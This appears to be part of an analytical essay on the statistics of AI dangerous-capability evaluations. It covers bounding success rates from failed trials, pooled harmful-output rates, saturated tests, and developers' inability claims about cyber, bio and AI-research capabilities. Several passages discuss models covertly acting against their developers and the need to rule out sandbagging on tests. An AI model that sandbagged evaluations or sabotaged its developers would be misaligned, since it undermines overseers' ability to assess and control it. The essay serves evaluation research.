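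The audit pools outputs across prompts, so its harmful-output rate is an average. Bounds for single prompts would be much weaker. One harmless answer to each of AdvBench's 520 prompts bounds the average rate at 0.57%, but the rate for any particular prompt only at 95%. Lowering the bound for every prompt below 1% would take 155,480 harmless answers in total.

Pooling can make a dangerous result look reassuring. In Kaur's comparison of 1% with 0.5%, a single harmful answer in 520 trials favours the lower rate, because a model at 1% would have produced about five. That conclusion is correct for the average rate, but the prompt that produced the harmful answer might produce one every time.

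A model may give a harmless answer because it is refusing, not because it lacks the capability, so harmless answers on these suites support an inability claim only if the evaluators removed the safeguards first.

### Inability claims in late 2026

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that several published negative results were underpowered matters less for capabilities that models have since demonstrated. The Zero Energy results make it hard to claim that OpenAI's newest models cannot break into a company network without human help, unless the claim is limited to networks with active defenders.

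Anthropic has also stopped relying on claims that its models lack dangerous capabilities for some biological and chemical risks. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against the model helping with weapons development, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. It called the decision precautionary. Its tests no longer supported a claim that the model wasn't dangerous, although they hadn't shown that it was. The trading platform Webull reports that by August 2026 the company was acting as though its models could significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

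Some negative results remain in biology. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise worked on catastrophic scenarios. No participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credibly executable. If each participant counts as one attempt, a trial of 20 people with no such plan puts an upper bound of 14% on the success rate. A bound of 1% would require 299 participants, almost twice as many as in the whole trial by Hong and colleagues.

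Developers also still argue that their models can't do AI research well enough to speed it up dramatically. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although models are automating some parts of it. This claim covers the whole process, in which people remain involved, so it could be true even if a model were very good at many of the steps.

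Test failures no longer provide much support for claims that Anthropic's models lack a dangerous capability. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the autonomy tests in the company's February 2026 report were mostly saturated, meaning that the models already solved nearly everything in them. The finding about capability therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR, which evaluates AI models independently, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Neither source can be used to calculate a bound on the success rate, because a saturated test provides no failures and a survey doesn't record attempts at a task.

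The company's next report, in August, still rated this risk as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

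The clearest remaining inability claim concerns models acting against their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do this unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively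 lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. This kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

A bound on the highest success rate across tasks could help support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model acting covertly may get few attempts, because a failure could expose it. If it got only one, 59 straight failures in testing at each covert task would be enough to bound its chance of success below 5%, with 95% confidence. But the evaluators would also need evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

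### Why evaluators make so few attempts

Evaluators have good reasons for not running every task 299 times. A few attempts at a realistic attack can provide more useful evidence than thousands of answers to quiz questions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that automated tests are relatively quick but often give an incomplete picture. Red-teaming by experts and trials with human participants take longer, but they can examine complex scenarios and provide better evidence about the real world.

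Realistic tasks also take a long time to build. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy network and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. At that pace, one team would need about 21 years to build 50 such networks.

Attempts at a network that already exists can be cheap by comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, 299 runs would cost $14,950, although failed runs would probably cost more because the model would keep going until it reached a limit. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a government institute or a large developer to stop after a dozen failures if the result will support a claim that the model can't do the task.

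Outside evaluators may also be short of time. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. Running each task 299 times would have meant about 150 runs per working day. METR did not need a 1% bound, because it was assessing whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, not verifying compliance with a specific threshold.

Harder tasks are often more useful than more attempts. The Decoder reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR was reaching the limits of its method, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities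 relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

A model could also clearly have a success rate of 1% or more on tasks much longer than its time horizon, so a time horizon is very different from a limit on what the model can do. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would then complete 1% of tasks that take a person about 1,600 hours, or nine months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for tasks that long.

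The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. The first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer already considers safe. This takes few resources, but a model with a lower average score can still be better at one dangerous task. The second tests whether the model can remove a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. This corresponds to bounding the success rate at one necessary step of an attack. The third simulates most of an attack. It is the most realistic, but evaluators can usually run the fewest attempts.

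The forum recommends several runs with varied prompts to check that results are consistent, but that takes far fewer runs than bounding a success rate at 1%. The US guidance in NIST AI 800-3 also focuses on averages. It distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, both of which are averages over questions.

Skilled red-teaming can make a small number of trials informative. In an illustration by Kaur, a team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. One failed campaign by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. A failed campaign is evidence against a 90% success rate, but it does little to rule out a 1% rate, at which a campaign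 would almost certainly fail too.

Evaluators also combine test results with expert judgement, which can greatly change how many trials Kaur's method requires. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that before testing, the model's rate of harmful outputs seems equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. Release is then justified after 915 trials without a harmful output. If experts put the odds of the higher rate at 1 to 10, the number falls to 458. At odds of 1 to 100, the method requires no trials, so the experts should have to state and defend their odds before anyone sees the results.
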